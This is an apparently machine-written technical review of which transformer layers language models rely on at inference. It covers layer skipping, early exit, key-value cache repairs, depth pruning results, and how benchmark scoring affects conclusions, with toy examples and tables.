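# Which layers a language model uses at inference: evidence from layer skipping and early exit

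## What does a transformer layer do, and what does it mean to skip one or stop early?

A transformer language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. To produce each token, the model passes a vector of numbers through a stack of layers, and the vector that leaves the last layer determines a probability for every possible next token. Small open models have roughly 24 to 32 layers, and larger ones have more. The model normally uses every layer for every token, whether the token is easy to predict, like the end of a stock phrase, or hard, like the last digit of a sum.

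Layer skipping and early exit send a token through only some of the layers. Layer skipping passes the token's vector past a layer unchanged, and the later layers still run. Early exit predicts the next token from an intermediate layer and skips all the later ones. Engineers use both mainly to save computation. Researchers also use them to study which layers a task needs. If the model gives the same answer without a layer, perhaps the task did not need that layer. Whether this inference holds depends on exactly what the experimenter did to the layer and on what "need" means.

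Many of these experiments use instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning further trains a language model on requests paired with good responses, often followed by training on human preferences, so that the model answers a request instead of just continuing the text. It changes the model's weights but not the number of layers or how they are connected, so the equations below hold for models with or without instruction tuning.

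### The path of one token

The model first looks up a vector for the token, its embedding $h_0$. Each layer then computes two updates. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP sublayer (a small feed-forward network) transforms each token's vector on its own. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write layer $l$ as follows, here with the two additions merged into one line:

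$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l + a_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before the sublayer works on it, hence the name "pre-norm" for this design. The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. It has 1,536 entries in the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, studies, and 3,584 in a 7-billion-parameter one. After the last of $L$ layers comes the output step:

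$$y = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\,W^{out})$$

Multiplying by the output matrix $W^{out}$ gives one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, this multiplication is large. Kaplan estimates that in the smaller model it takes about as much computation as five ordinary layers, which is one reason not to check for a finished answer after every layer.

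Because each layer only adds, the final vector is the embedding plus a sum of updates:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}(a_l + m_l)$$

Skipping layer $s$ means setting $h_{s+1} = h_s$. The next layer still receives a vector of the right width, in coordinates it can mostly use. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that the coordinates will be usable. Each layer could rotate the whole space, and then the layers after a skipped one would receive input they couldn't use. But because each layer adds its output to its input, training can easily keep the coordinates the same, and in practice it mostly does.

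Skipping a layer removes its term from the sum and also changes the terms of all later layers, because they compute their updates from a changed vector. Csordás and colleagues measure this second effect by running a prompt twice, once with layer $s$ and once without, and comparing what each later layer adds in the two runs.

### Measuring what a layer changed

A toy model illustrates the measurements. It has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, and a residual stream of two numbers, the scores for "yes" and "no". It has no normalisation, and its layers, unlike real ones, each add a fixed update regardless of input.

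| Layer | Update | Vector after the layer | Length | Cosine with the layer's input | Answer read here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| embedding | | (1, 0) | 1.00 | | yes |
| 0 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 0.894 | yes |
| 1 | (0, 2) | (2, 3) | 3.61 | 0.868 | no |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (3, 4) | 5.00 | 0.998 | no |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (4, 3) | 5.00 | 0.960 | yes |
| 4 | (2, 1) | (6, 4) | 7.21 | 0.998 | yes |
| 5 | (1, 2) | (7, 6) | 9.22 | 0.993 | yes |

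The length column is the L2 norm, and the cosine column compares directions while ignoring length:

$$\lVert h \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k h_k^2} \qquad \cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert_2 \, \lVert v \rVert_2}$$

Layer 3 in the table changes the answer from "no" to "yes", even though it adds nothing to the vector's length and makes the smallest update relative to the vector it receives (1.41 against 5). A rule based only on length would mark this layer as unused. *Void in Language Models* (Shemiranifar, 2025) applies such a rule to instruction-tuned models.

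Two uses of cosine similarity are easy to confuse. Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, compare a layer's output with its input, as the table does, and take a value near 1 as a sign that the layer barely changed the vector's direction. Csordás and colleagues compare the layer's update with the vector it is added to. A value near 0 then suggests that the layer wrote something new, a positive value that it strengthened what was already present, and a negative value that it erased something. This second cosine is −0.14 for layer 3 of the toy model. These interpretations are rough, because if a layer erases one thing and writes another, the cosine shows only the erasure.

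### Reading a prediction before the last layer

The last column of the table applies the output step to an unfinished vector. In a real model this is the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\,W^{out}$$

with softmax afterwards if one wants probabilities. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out, this amounts to setting the updates of all remaining layers to zero. An early exit that uses the model's own output matrix emits exactly this reading as its token.

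Zero is a somewhat arbitrary stand-in. If the remaining layers add roughly the same thing to every vector, the output matrix has come to expect that addition, and a reading without it can be garbage. Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token again. Their remedy, the tuned lens, first passes the vector through a trained matrix $A_l$ and offset $b_l$, one pair per layer:

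$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$ so that the reading matches the model's final distribution as closely as possible. KL divergence measures the mismatch and is zero when the two distributions agree.

A lens trained on a base model can also work on an instruction-tuned one. Belrose and colleagues applied a tuned lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, its instruction-tuned descendant. On a corpus of assistant conversations, they found no significant difference between this lens and one trained on Vicuna itself. On general text, the LLaMA lens was worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte. At least in this pair, instruction tuning left the intermediate vectors in much the same coordinates.

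The logit lens and the tuned lens measure different things, so the tuned lens's closer fit to the final output does not by itself make it the better choice. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit lens to measure how close a vector already is to a state that the model's own output matrix can decode into the answer. A tuned lens partly compensates for the later layers, so it can decode an answer at a depth where the model's output matrix cannot.

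### Four ways to leave a layer out

*Removing a layer for every input* means deleting it from the model. Without layer 3, the toy model has five layers and ends at (6, 7), so the answer becomes "no". A test of the deletion measures its average effect over the prompts the experimenter tried.

*Skipping a layer for some tokens* leaves it available for the others. A halting rule (a test applied layer by layer) or a router (a small trained component) determines whether the layer runs for each token. A token that skips layer 3 ends at (6, 7), while its neighbour may go through all six layers and end at (7, 6). In a real model, the neighbour also attends to the token that skipped, so a skip at one position can change the prediction at another.

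*Early exit* can skip only consecutive layers at the end of the model. If the toy model stops after layer 3, it reads (4, 3) and answers "yes", as the full model does, without running layers 4 and 5. If it stops after layer 2, it answers "no". *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to decide when to stop. The model computes a confidence score after each layer and emits the token at the first layer where the score reaches a threshold. If no score reaches the threshold, the model runs all its layers.

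*Zeroing activations* can mean two different operations. Zeroing the update of layer 3 is arithmetically the same as skipping the layer, and the toy model ends at (6, 7). Zeroing the whole vector after layer 3 erases everything the model had accumulated. Layers 4 and 5 then add (3, 3), and the result is a tie. The mask formula in Shemiranifar sets a token's activations to zero, which, read literally, means zeroing the whole vector. But the tested models kept most of their accuracy under the mask, so the code more likely zeroes only the layer's update. In both cases the layer has already run by the time the mask applies, so the method saves no computation, as Shemiranifar acknowledges.

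### Where adaptive depth came from

The idea that a network could set its own depth is older than the transformer. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) added a halting unit to recurrent networks, which update a state step by step. The unit outputs a number between 0 and 1 after each internal step, and the network stops once these numbers add up to 0.99. A "ponder cost" in the training objective penalises extra steps. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) used the same mechanism in a transformer that applies one shared layer repeatedly, with each position halting separately. On a set of short question-answering tasks, the model averaged 2.3 steps when the answer needed one supporting fact, 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three. Later results are less encouraging. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a Universal Transformer of this kind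 took barely more steps on problems that needed more depth than its training examples, and its accuracy fell to chance on graph-search problems from 8 hops onward.

*Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (Elbayad, Gu and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to a stack of distinct layers, as in today's language models. On German–English translation, its models matched a standard model while using less than a quarter of the decoder layers. All these networks were trained with halting or early prediction. An ordinary instruction-tuned model is trained without either, so a halting rule added afterwards has to rely on vectors that training never prepared for an early stop.

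### The key-value cache and the gap an exit leaves

Distinct layers complicate how attention accesses earlier tokens. A model works in two phases. During prompt processing (also called "prefill"), it processes all the prompt tokens together, layer by layer. During response generation, it produces one token per pass, and each new token depends on the ones before it.

In both phases, attention at layer $l$ forms a query $q$ from the current token's vector and compares it with a key from each earlier token. The result is a weighted average of those tokens' values:

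$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $K$ and $V$ collect the keys and values and $d$ is the length of a key. Each layer has its own matrices for making keys and values, and makes them from the earlier token's vector *at that same layer*. They do not change afterwards, so the model stores them. This store is the key-value cache, and it spares the model from recomputing the whole context for every new token.

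Suppose the fifth token in the toy model exits after layer 3. Layers 4 and 5 never compute a key or a value for it. If the sixth token then runs through all six layers, the cache at layer 4 has entries for the first four tokens but not the fifth. Shen and Zou call this "KV Cache Absence". Skipping a middle layer also leaves an entry missing, as *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers* (2024) notes. Removing a layer for every input avoids this problem because no later token uses that layer. Zeroing avoids it too, because every layer still runs.

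The classic fix, from Elbayad and colleagues, is to copy the token's last vector to all the layers above and let each of them compute its own key and value from the copy. Schuster and colleagues measured how much this copying alone hurts the output, using an 8-layer encoder-decoder model that summarised news articles. They let each token exit at the earliest layer whose top choice matched the full model's, so that only the copied states could make the output diverge. Tokens used 1.53 layers on average, and the summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text, against 38.32 for the full model. When they copied the finished keys and values upward instead of the vector, the score fell to 23.02. The upper layers' key and value matrices therefore mattered a lot, even where the rest of those layers hardly did. This model was trained to make predictions from its early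 layers, so the result may not hold for a model trained without that.

The repair is still in use, so even a "skipped" layer may do some computation. *Decoupled Early Exits for Task-Dependent Compute Allocation in Flow-Matching VLAs* (2026) applies it in a robot-control model, where each skipped layer runs only its normalisation, its key and value projections, and a positional rotation of the key.

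Other repairs avoid the approximation but have their own drawbacks. *SkipDecode* (2023) requires each token to exit at the same layer as the previous token or at a lower one, so no token needs a layer that an earlier token missed. A model can also compute the missing entries exactly, but only when a later token needs them. This shortens the wait for each token but doesn't reduce total computation. In *LayerSkip* (2024), the first few layers draft several tokens and the remaining layers check the draft, so every layer still runs. Masking hides an exited token from the layers it did not reach.

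Shen and Zou compared several of these cache repairs on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, using school mathematics problems. At equal accuracy, masking required tokens to pass through the most layers, to make up for the missing context. The average depth reported in an early-exit experiment therefore depends partly on how the cache is repaired. Their own system fills the cache by sending an exited token through compressed 4-bit copies of the remaining layers. This is fast, but it is closer to running the late layers at lower precision than to stopping early, so it provides little evidence about whether those layers were needed.

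### Three senses of "used"

A layer can count as used if the computer executed it, if it changed the vector, or if the output depended on it. Execution affects speed. Norms and cosines measure the change to the vector. Detecting dependence requires intervening on the layer and checking the output.

A layer can have a large effect by one of these measures and a small effect by another. In the toy model, layer 3 left the vector's length unchanged but determined the answer. A layer that added (5, 5) would make the vector much longer but leave the probabilities unchanged, since softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. The first pattern also appears in real models. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half add much less to the residual stream than earlier ones and have little influence on what later layers compute, yet skipping them disturbs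 the output prediction about as much as skipping earlier ones.

*Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (Li, Shang and Luo, 2026) makes a similar distinction for models that scale each layer's update according to the input. In one such design, FeatureGate, the scaling factors varied from token to token. Across seven small models, however, replacing them with one fixed average per layer kept 98.70% of their advantage over a single average for the whole network. FeatureGate also executed every layer and ran 30.8% slower than the plain model. In a second model, MUDDPythia-1.4B, using mixing coefficients computed for a different input raised the prediction loss by 1.91, a very large increase. Its output therefore did depend on input-specific control, but it also executed every layer.

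Whether a model depends on a layer can vary with the output being measured. Skipping a layer may shift the probabilities without changing the top token, or change a token without changing a benchmark score. It may also leave the current token unchanged but alter the keys and values that later tokens use. Multiple-choice accuracy, the most common measure in layer-removal experiments, detects only shifts large enough to change which option scores highest.

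## Which layers can be removed for every input?

Deleting a layer for every input is the least selective of the four interventions and the easiest to interpret. The shortened model has no halting threshold to tune and no missing cache entries, so any change in its answers comes from the missing layer. Engineers call this depth pruning and use it to make models smaller. Four papers from 2024 used it to study what layers do, and most later work builds on them. These four papers mainly tested base models, so their results apply to instruction-tuned models only by analogy.

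### Four experiments from 2024

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, ranked layers by how far each one turns the residual stream. Their score, Block Influence, is one minus the cosine between the vector entering layer $i$ and the vector leaving it, averaged over texts $X$ and token positions $t$:

$$BI_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{X,t}\,\frac{X_{i,t}^\top X_{i+1,t}}{\lVert X_{i,t}\rVert_2\,\lVert X_{i+1,t}\rVert_2}$$

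ShortGPT ran passages from books through each model, scored every layer and deleted the lowest-scoring ones. Counting from 0, these were layers 21 to 29 of the 32 in Llama-2-7B and layers 26 to 35 of the 40 in Llama-2-13B. The deleted layers were consecutive in both models, even though each layer was scored separately.

Without any retraining, the smaller model kept nearly all of its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%. It lost a quarter of its score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and almost all of its score on XSum, which asks for one-sentence summaries of news articles. Much of this difference may come from how the tests are scored. Men and colleagues then replaced the deleted layers with small MLPs and trained the result on 50 billion tokens. The average over 13 benchmarks rose only from 41.22 to 43.16,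 while the full model averaged 47.78.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for the best block to delete instead of the best single layers. For a block of $n$ layers they measured the angle between the vector entering the block and the vector leaving it, at the last token of each text. They divided this angle by 180°, so the measure runs from 0 when the two vectors point the same way to 1 when they point in opposite directions.

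They deleted the block with the smallest angle and then usually "healed" the model by briefly fine-tuning small added weight matrices on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. Across seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, MMLU accuracy stayed roughly flat as they deleted larger blocks, then dropped suddenly to the level of random guessing. The drop came after they removed 45–55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models. Llama-2-70B's scores on HellaSwag and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell as soon as they removed any layers.

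If a model performs well after healing, its remaining layers can learn to do without the deleted ones, but the original model may still have used them. Gromov and colleagues also tried a cruder method, deleting the deepest layers except the last. Accuracy quickly fell to near guessing without healing, but after healing this method did almost as well as the careful search. The unhealed runs are therefore better evidence of which layers the original model used.

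In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) made much smaller cuts, deleting one layer at a time from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models without fine-tuning. They counted how often the top token stayed the same on a large sample of text. They also swapped neighbouring layers, so both still ran but in reverse order.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) skipped a block of layers in the middle of Llama-2-7B, widened the block outwards step by step, and did the same with the 13B and 70B versions. Scores declined gradually, and the curves for the three sizes looked alike when plotted against the share of layers skipped. The main experiments kept the weights frozen. In a side experiment on science exam questions, fine-tuning the shortened 7B model helped if less than 30% of the layers were missing and hurt if more were.

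| Experiment | Model | Layers removed | Measure | Full model | After removal | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 9 of 32 | MMLU | 45.39 | 43.96 | no |
| | | | HellaSwag | 71.26 | 53.02 | no |
| | | | XSum | 19.40 | 0.67 | no |
| | Llama-2-13B | 10 of 40 | MMLU | 55.00 | 54.69 | no |
| | | | XSum | 23.45 | 17.59 | no |
| Gromov and colleagues | Llama-2-70B | up to about 40% of 80 | MMLU | about 69 | little changed; guessing beyond 40–50% | yes, briefly |
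| Lad and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia | 1 | same top token | 100% | 72–95%; far less without the first layer | no |
| Sun, Pickett and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | central block of growing size | median of five benchmarks, rescaled | 1 | gradual decline towards 0 (guessing) | no |

*ShortGPT* reports two different MMLU scores for the 13B model with a quarter of its layers removed, 52.2 in the introduction and 54.69 in the results table. With either score, the drop from the full model is small relative to the share of layers removed.

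### Early, middle and late layers

The experiments agree that the first layer is needed. Deleting it ruined every model that Lad and colleagues tried, whatever its size or family. The damaged models' predictions were very uncertain, with probability spread over many tokens. Belrose and colleagues had already found in 2023 that the first layer was the only one whose deletion mattered much. Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer is an extension of the embedding, which moves the token's vector into the coordinates that all later layers use. If so, deleting it gives the next layers vectors unlike those they were trained on.

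The sensitive region may span a few layers. Sun, Pickett and colleagues compared the vectors at every depth of Llama-2-13B and found that they form four groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, a long middle, and the last one or two layers.

The evidence on the last layer is more mixed. Belrose and colleagues deleted it and saw almost no increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In Llama-2-7B, however, Men and colleagues found that deleting the last layer raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Nearly all of the increase came from the MLP sublayer. Deleting only that sublayer raised perplexity to 12.35, while deleting only the attention sublayer raised it to 7.65. They suspect that the final MLP works as part of the output step. Gromov and colleagues also advise against ever dropping the last layer, because the blocks that include it change the vector's direction the most.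 The effect of removing it probably depends on the model. When Lad and colleagues swapped the last two layers, some models broke down, while the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

The papers disagree about which layers between the two ends are most removable. Men and colleagues and Gromov and colleagues find them late in the stack, just before the end, while Lad and colleagues and Sun, Pickett and colleagues emphasise the middle. The disagreement is partly due to experimental design, because an experiment that always removes a block growing from the centre cannot show that removing later layers would do less damage. The ten central layers of Llama-2-7B are roughly layers 11 to 20, which do not overlap with the nine that Men and colleagues removed. The model still works to some degree after either cut, but making both would remove 19 of 32 layers, or 59%, which is more than the Llama-2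 models could lose without failing in the experiments of Gromov and colleagues.

The choice of score also matters, because cosine-based scores like Block Influence predict the damage from deleting a layer rather poorly. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) deleted layers one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo models and compared the loss of accuracy on ten datasets with the cosine score. They left out the first two and last two layers, which are obviously important. The strength of the correlation was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. Layer 16 of OLMo has a very low cosine score, yet deleting it cut accuracy by 66% on average and reduced it to chance level on a set of hard science questions.

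A better ranking can also make more layers removable. Hinostroza and colleagues ranked the layers of Llama-3-8B by how much accuracy fell on HellaSwag's training set when each was deleted. With 22% of the layers removed in this order, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag stayed above 75%, whereas with a cosine ranking it fell at once. So the early losses that Gromov and colleagues saw on this benchmark may come partly from deleting the wrong layers. The comparison is a bit unequal, though, because a ranking fitted to HellaSwag finds layers that can be removed with little loss on HellaSwag, and these may be needed for other tasks.

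Results for newer models also depend on the method. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared two tests of whether two layers are equivalent: replacement, which copies one layer's weights into the other's position, and interchange, which swaps the two layers. Garcia measured how much each change altered the model's predictions and used the results to choose layers to delete. In Qwen3-8B, deleting the layers chosen by replacement did several times more damage than deleting those chosen by interchange. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests did about equally well. A third criterion, the similarity of the vectors at different layers, selected layer 7 of Qwen3-8B as the first to delete, which raised perplexity by 9.6%. Interchange selected layer 17, and deleting it raised perplexity by 2.5%.

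Most studies of language models still find the redundancy in the middle-to-late layers, according to the literature review in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026). The review also cites recent work on Llama and Qwen models in which the pattern changed substantially with the objective used to rank the layers. The middle-to-late layers are therefore a reasonable place to look first in an ordinary language model, though the layers a particular model can lose may differ.

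### Why a model often tolerates the loss of a layer

The middle layers can be removed, but they seem to make different contributions in shared coordinates rather than all doing the same thing. When Sun, Pickett and colleagues replaced a block of middle layers with copies of the central one, the result was much worse than skipping the block, and scores soon fell to chance. Running the middle layers in reverse or random order did less harm than skipping them. Lad and colleagues similarly found that swapping two middle layers hurts less than deleting one. If the layers do share coordinates, deleting one would lose its contribution but leave the others usable, whereas repeating one layer would push the vector into a region unlike those the later layers were trained on.

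The size of each contribution relative to the residual stream matters too. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation of why the stream grows. Suppose each of $L$ layers adds an independent random update $u_l$ of length 1. If the updates have no preferred direction, the cross terms average out to zero and only the squared lengths remain:

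$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \sum_{l=1}^{L} u_l \Big\rVert_2^2 = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert u_l\rVert_2^2 = L$$

The stream's typical length is then $\sqrt{L}$. In a pre-norm model, each sublayer works on a rescaled copy of the stream, so a longer stream does not by itself produce a longer update. A late layer therefore adds an update of ordinary size to a much longer vector.

Take an update of length 1, perpendicular to the vector it joins. If that vector has length $r$, the update turns it by $\arctan(1/r)$:

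| Length of the vector | Turn | Cosine | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.6° | 0.894 | 0.106 |
| 20 | 2.9° | 0.9988 | 0.0012 |

The same update turns the longer vector about nine times less. Block Influence falls by a factor of about 85, because for small angles one minus the cosine shrinks with the square of the angle. A late layer can therefore score low because its update is small or because the residual stream is long. The output step rescales the final vector, so the output depends mostly on the vector's direction, which changes only slightly when one late update is removed.

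Men and colleagues make the same argument, with a proof that covers randomly initialised models. They also removed a quarter of the layers from Mamba-2.8B and RWKV-7B, two non-transformer models that use the same pre-norm arrangement. Mamba-2.8B kept 90% of its average score and RWKV-7B kept 73%. This suggests that tolerance to layer removal comes at least partly from the residual structure and does not require attention.

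Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, go further and treat the weak late layers as a defect of training. They report that nearly half the layers in models of the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families are less effective than expected. They attribute this to pre-norm, under which the variance of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth, much faster than in the derivation above, so a late layer's output nearly equals its input. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) links this accumulated variance to vanishing gradients, which leave a layer with little signal to learn from. On this view, late layers can be removed because they learned little during training.

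The best evidence that pre-norm makes later layers easier to remove comes from models that differ only in where they normalise. *Mix-LN* (2024) compares small pre-norm models with post-norm ones, which normalise the residual stream itself after each update. In the post-norm models, the first few layers change the vector least, and later layers become more distinct. A pre-norm model with 130 million parameters shows the reverse, and most of its layers after the first can be removed with negligible loss of performance. At much greater depths, *LayerRoPE* (2026) finds that pre-norm models stop improving after 256 layers and get worse at 512.

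Growth of the stream may not be the whole explanation, because training can make the updates grow as well. The derivation in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* implies that a layer must produce an update of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to overwrite the stream, and trained models do produce larger outputs at greater depth. The learned scaling factors in their normalisation step probably make this possible.

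Sun, Song and colleagues' proposed remedy, which multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$ to keep the variance down, has also had mixed results. If variance were the main problem, this scaling should make the late layers more useful, but *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) finds that it concentrates computation in earlier layers. In the *LayerRoPE* experiments, models with this scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while plain pre-norm models got worse only at much greater depths.

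A small turn also doesn't guarantee a small effect. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that for any score above zero, there is a transformer with perfect accuracy whose lowest-scoring layer has exactly that score, and whose accuracy drops to zero without that layer. In their construction, later layers amplify a slight change until it determines the answer. Hinostroza and colleagues believe something similar happens after layer 16 of OLMo. Growth under pre-norm explains quite well why late layers turn the vector so little, and it makes tolerance to layer removal likely on average, but it doesn't show that any particular layer can be removed.

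### Why removable layers do not add up

If a model tolerates the loss of any one of ten layers, it may still fail without all ten. Men and colleagues give a clear example with a compressed version of Llama-2-7B. They removed more and more layers in order of Block Influence, without retraining:

| Layers removed | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.03 | 43.17 |
| 1 | 8.37 | 42.88 |
| 3 | 9.44 | 42.31 |
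| 4 | 10.24 | 41.62 |
| 5 | 11.42 | 43.17 |
| 8 | 22.29 | 41.68 |
| 9 | 40.78 | 43.35 |

Removing a ninth layer raised perplexity by 18.5, more than the first eight removals together, but did not lower MMLU accuracy. Later removals should raise perplexity somewhat more than earlier ones, since the procedure removes the least influential layers first. But the influence scores come from the intact model, and after eight removals the remaining layers no longer receive the inputs on which they were scored.

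Small turns can also add up. If eight layers each turn the vector by 5 degrees, the total is about 14 degrees when the turns are in unrelated directions and 40 degrees when they are all in the same direction. Each layer's cosine is about 0.996 in both cases, but the block measure of Gromov and colleagues differs between them because it compares the vectors at the two ends of the block.

In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether it matters if the skipped layers are adjacent. They compared autoregressive models, which write from left to right, with diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several passes. Their main diffusion model was the 32-layer LLaDA-8B-Instruct. They skipped the same layers for every input, usually choosing those whose output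 was most similar to their input, with no two adjacent. The table shows the percentage of the full model's score that LLaDA kept on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions.

| How the skipped layers were chosen | GSM8K, 6 skipped | GSM8K, 8 skipped | HumanEval, 6 skipped | HumanEval, 8 skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar, none adjacent | 94 | 94 | 83 | 60 |
| Most similar, adjacent allowed | 95 | 40 | 70 | 8 |
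| Evenly spaced | 87 | 71 | 55 | 30 |
| Random | 77 | 62 | 36 | 21 |

With eight layers skipped, the model kept 94% of its full GSM8K score when no two skipped layers were adjacent, and 40% when adjacent layers could be skipped. With six skipped, allowing adjacent layers made no difference on GSM8K but lowered the share kept on HumanEval by 13 points. Eight layers chosen at random did better than the eight chosen by similarity with adjacent layers allowed. A plausible reason is that a layer between two skipped layers still receives a vector close to its usual input and can partly correct it, while after a long gap the next layer receives a vector from much earlier in the stack. Differences of a few points mean little here, since LLaDA kept 104% of its GSM8K score with seven layers skipped.

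Both this study and *ShortGPT* found that removing a long block of layers did serious harm on tasks that require the model to write out an answer, as GSM8K and HumanEval do. When *ShortGPT* removed nine consecutive layers from Llama-2-7B, the model could no longer summarise an article, although its MMLU score barely changed.

LLaDA is also an exception to the rule that the removable layers come late. Most of the layers skipped under the no-neighbours rule lie in the first 40–60% of its stack. Goel and colleagues attribute this to diffusion training. Dream-7B, a diffusion model initialised from the autoregressive Qwen2.5, kept a pattern of layer similarity close to that of Qwen2.5. The attribution is reasonable but not secure, because the comparison includes only one large diffusion model trained from scratch. LLaDA's early removable layers still weigh against explaining the location of removable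 layers by pre-norm alone. So does Goel and colleagues' finding that in LLaDA, Dream and Qwen2.5, the length of the residual stream stays fairly stable through the first 60–70% of the layers and then rises steeply, unlike the steady growth in the simple derivation.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model with 28 layers, lost most of its accuracy on GSM8K when four or six layers were skipped, even though no two skipped layers were adjacent. It solved 62% of the problems with every layer running, 66% with one skipped, 51% with two, 49% with three, 26% with four and 4% with six. Skipping one layer caused no measurable loss, while going from three to four nearly halved the score.

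Instruction tuning itself may reduce a model's tolerance for layer skipping. With four layers skipped, the base version of Dream-7B kept 68% of its GSM8K score, compared with 18% for the instruction-tuned version. The base version also did better on the other three benchmarks. However, Goel and colleagues describe optimising the choice of layers only for the base version, so part of the gap may come from which layers they skipped.

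## Does the task, or the way it is scored, change which layers look necessary?

Removing layers often leaves multiple-choice scores almost unchanged but ruins written answers. The tests behind this contrast differ in both task and scoring. MMLU requires factual knowledge and only a choice among four letters, while GSM8K requires arithmetic and a written solution. Finding out which difference matters means varying one and holding the other fixed. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) partly did this in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*. They deleted one layer at a time and repeated the test with several scoring methods and tasks, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen3-8B, an instruction-tuned model that can write out its reasoning before it answers.

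### One question scored three ways

Their three ways of scoring MMLU seem to be the standard variants in lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source testing program. The program's notes on *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, the paper that introduced MMLU, define all three. A question might be "Which planet has the shortest year?", with the options A. Venus, B. Mercury, C. Mars and D. Earth.

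To score by the likelihood of the options, the program gives the model a prompt containing the question and four labelled options. It runs the model once and takes whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" has the highest probability as the next token, ignoring every other token.

*Likelihood of a continuation.* The prompt contains the question without the options. The program appends each answer in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$:

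$$\log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid \text{question}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The answer with the highest sum counts as the model's choice. The program supplies the tokens itself, so a bad prediction at one position doesn't change the input at the next.

In *free generation*, the prompt again contains the options, but the model writes its answer token by token, and the program searches the text for that answer.

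Suppose that deleting a layer has damaged the model. With invented probabilities, the three methods might give:

| Scoring | Intact model | Damaged model | Damaged model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | B 0.90, A 0.05 | "The" 0.60, B 0.06, A 0.03 | correct |
| Continuation | Mercury 0.38, Venus 0.10 | Mercury 0.015, Venus 0.010 | correct |
| Generation | writes "B" | writes "The" and rambles | wrong |

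The damaged model still ranks the right answer above the three wrong ones, which is all the likelihood methods require. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after removing eight attention sublayers. The option letters were mostly in the tail of the distribution, where probabilities shifted less than at the top, and the most probable letter often stayed the same.

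A long written answer is harder still, because the model has to get many tokens right in a row. If each token has a 99% chance of being acceptable and one bad token ruins the answer, a 150-token solution succeeds only 22% of the time. At 99.9% per token, it succeeds 86% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real models recover from some errors, but the measurements of He and colleagues are consistent with it. The full and shortened models made similar predictions at the first step and diverged sharply afterwards, when each was continuing from its own earlier output.

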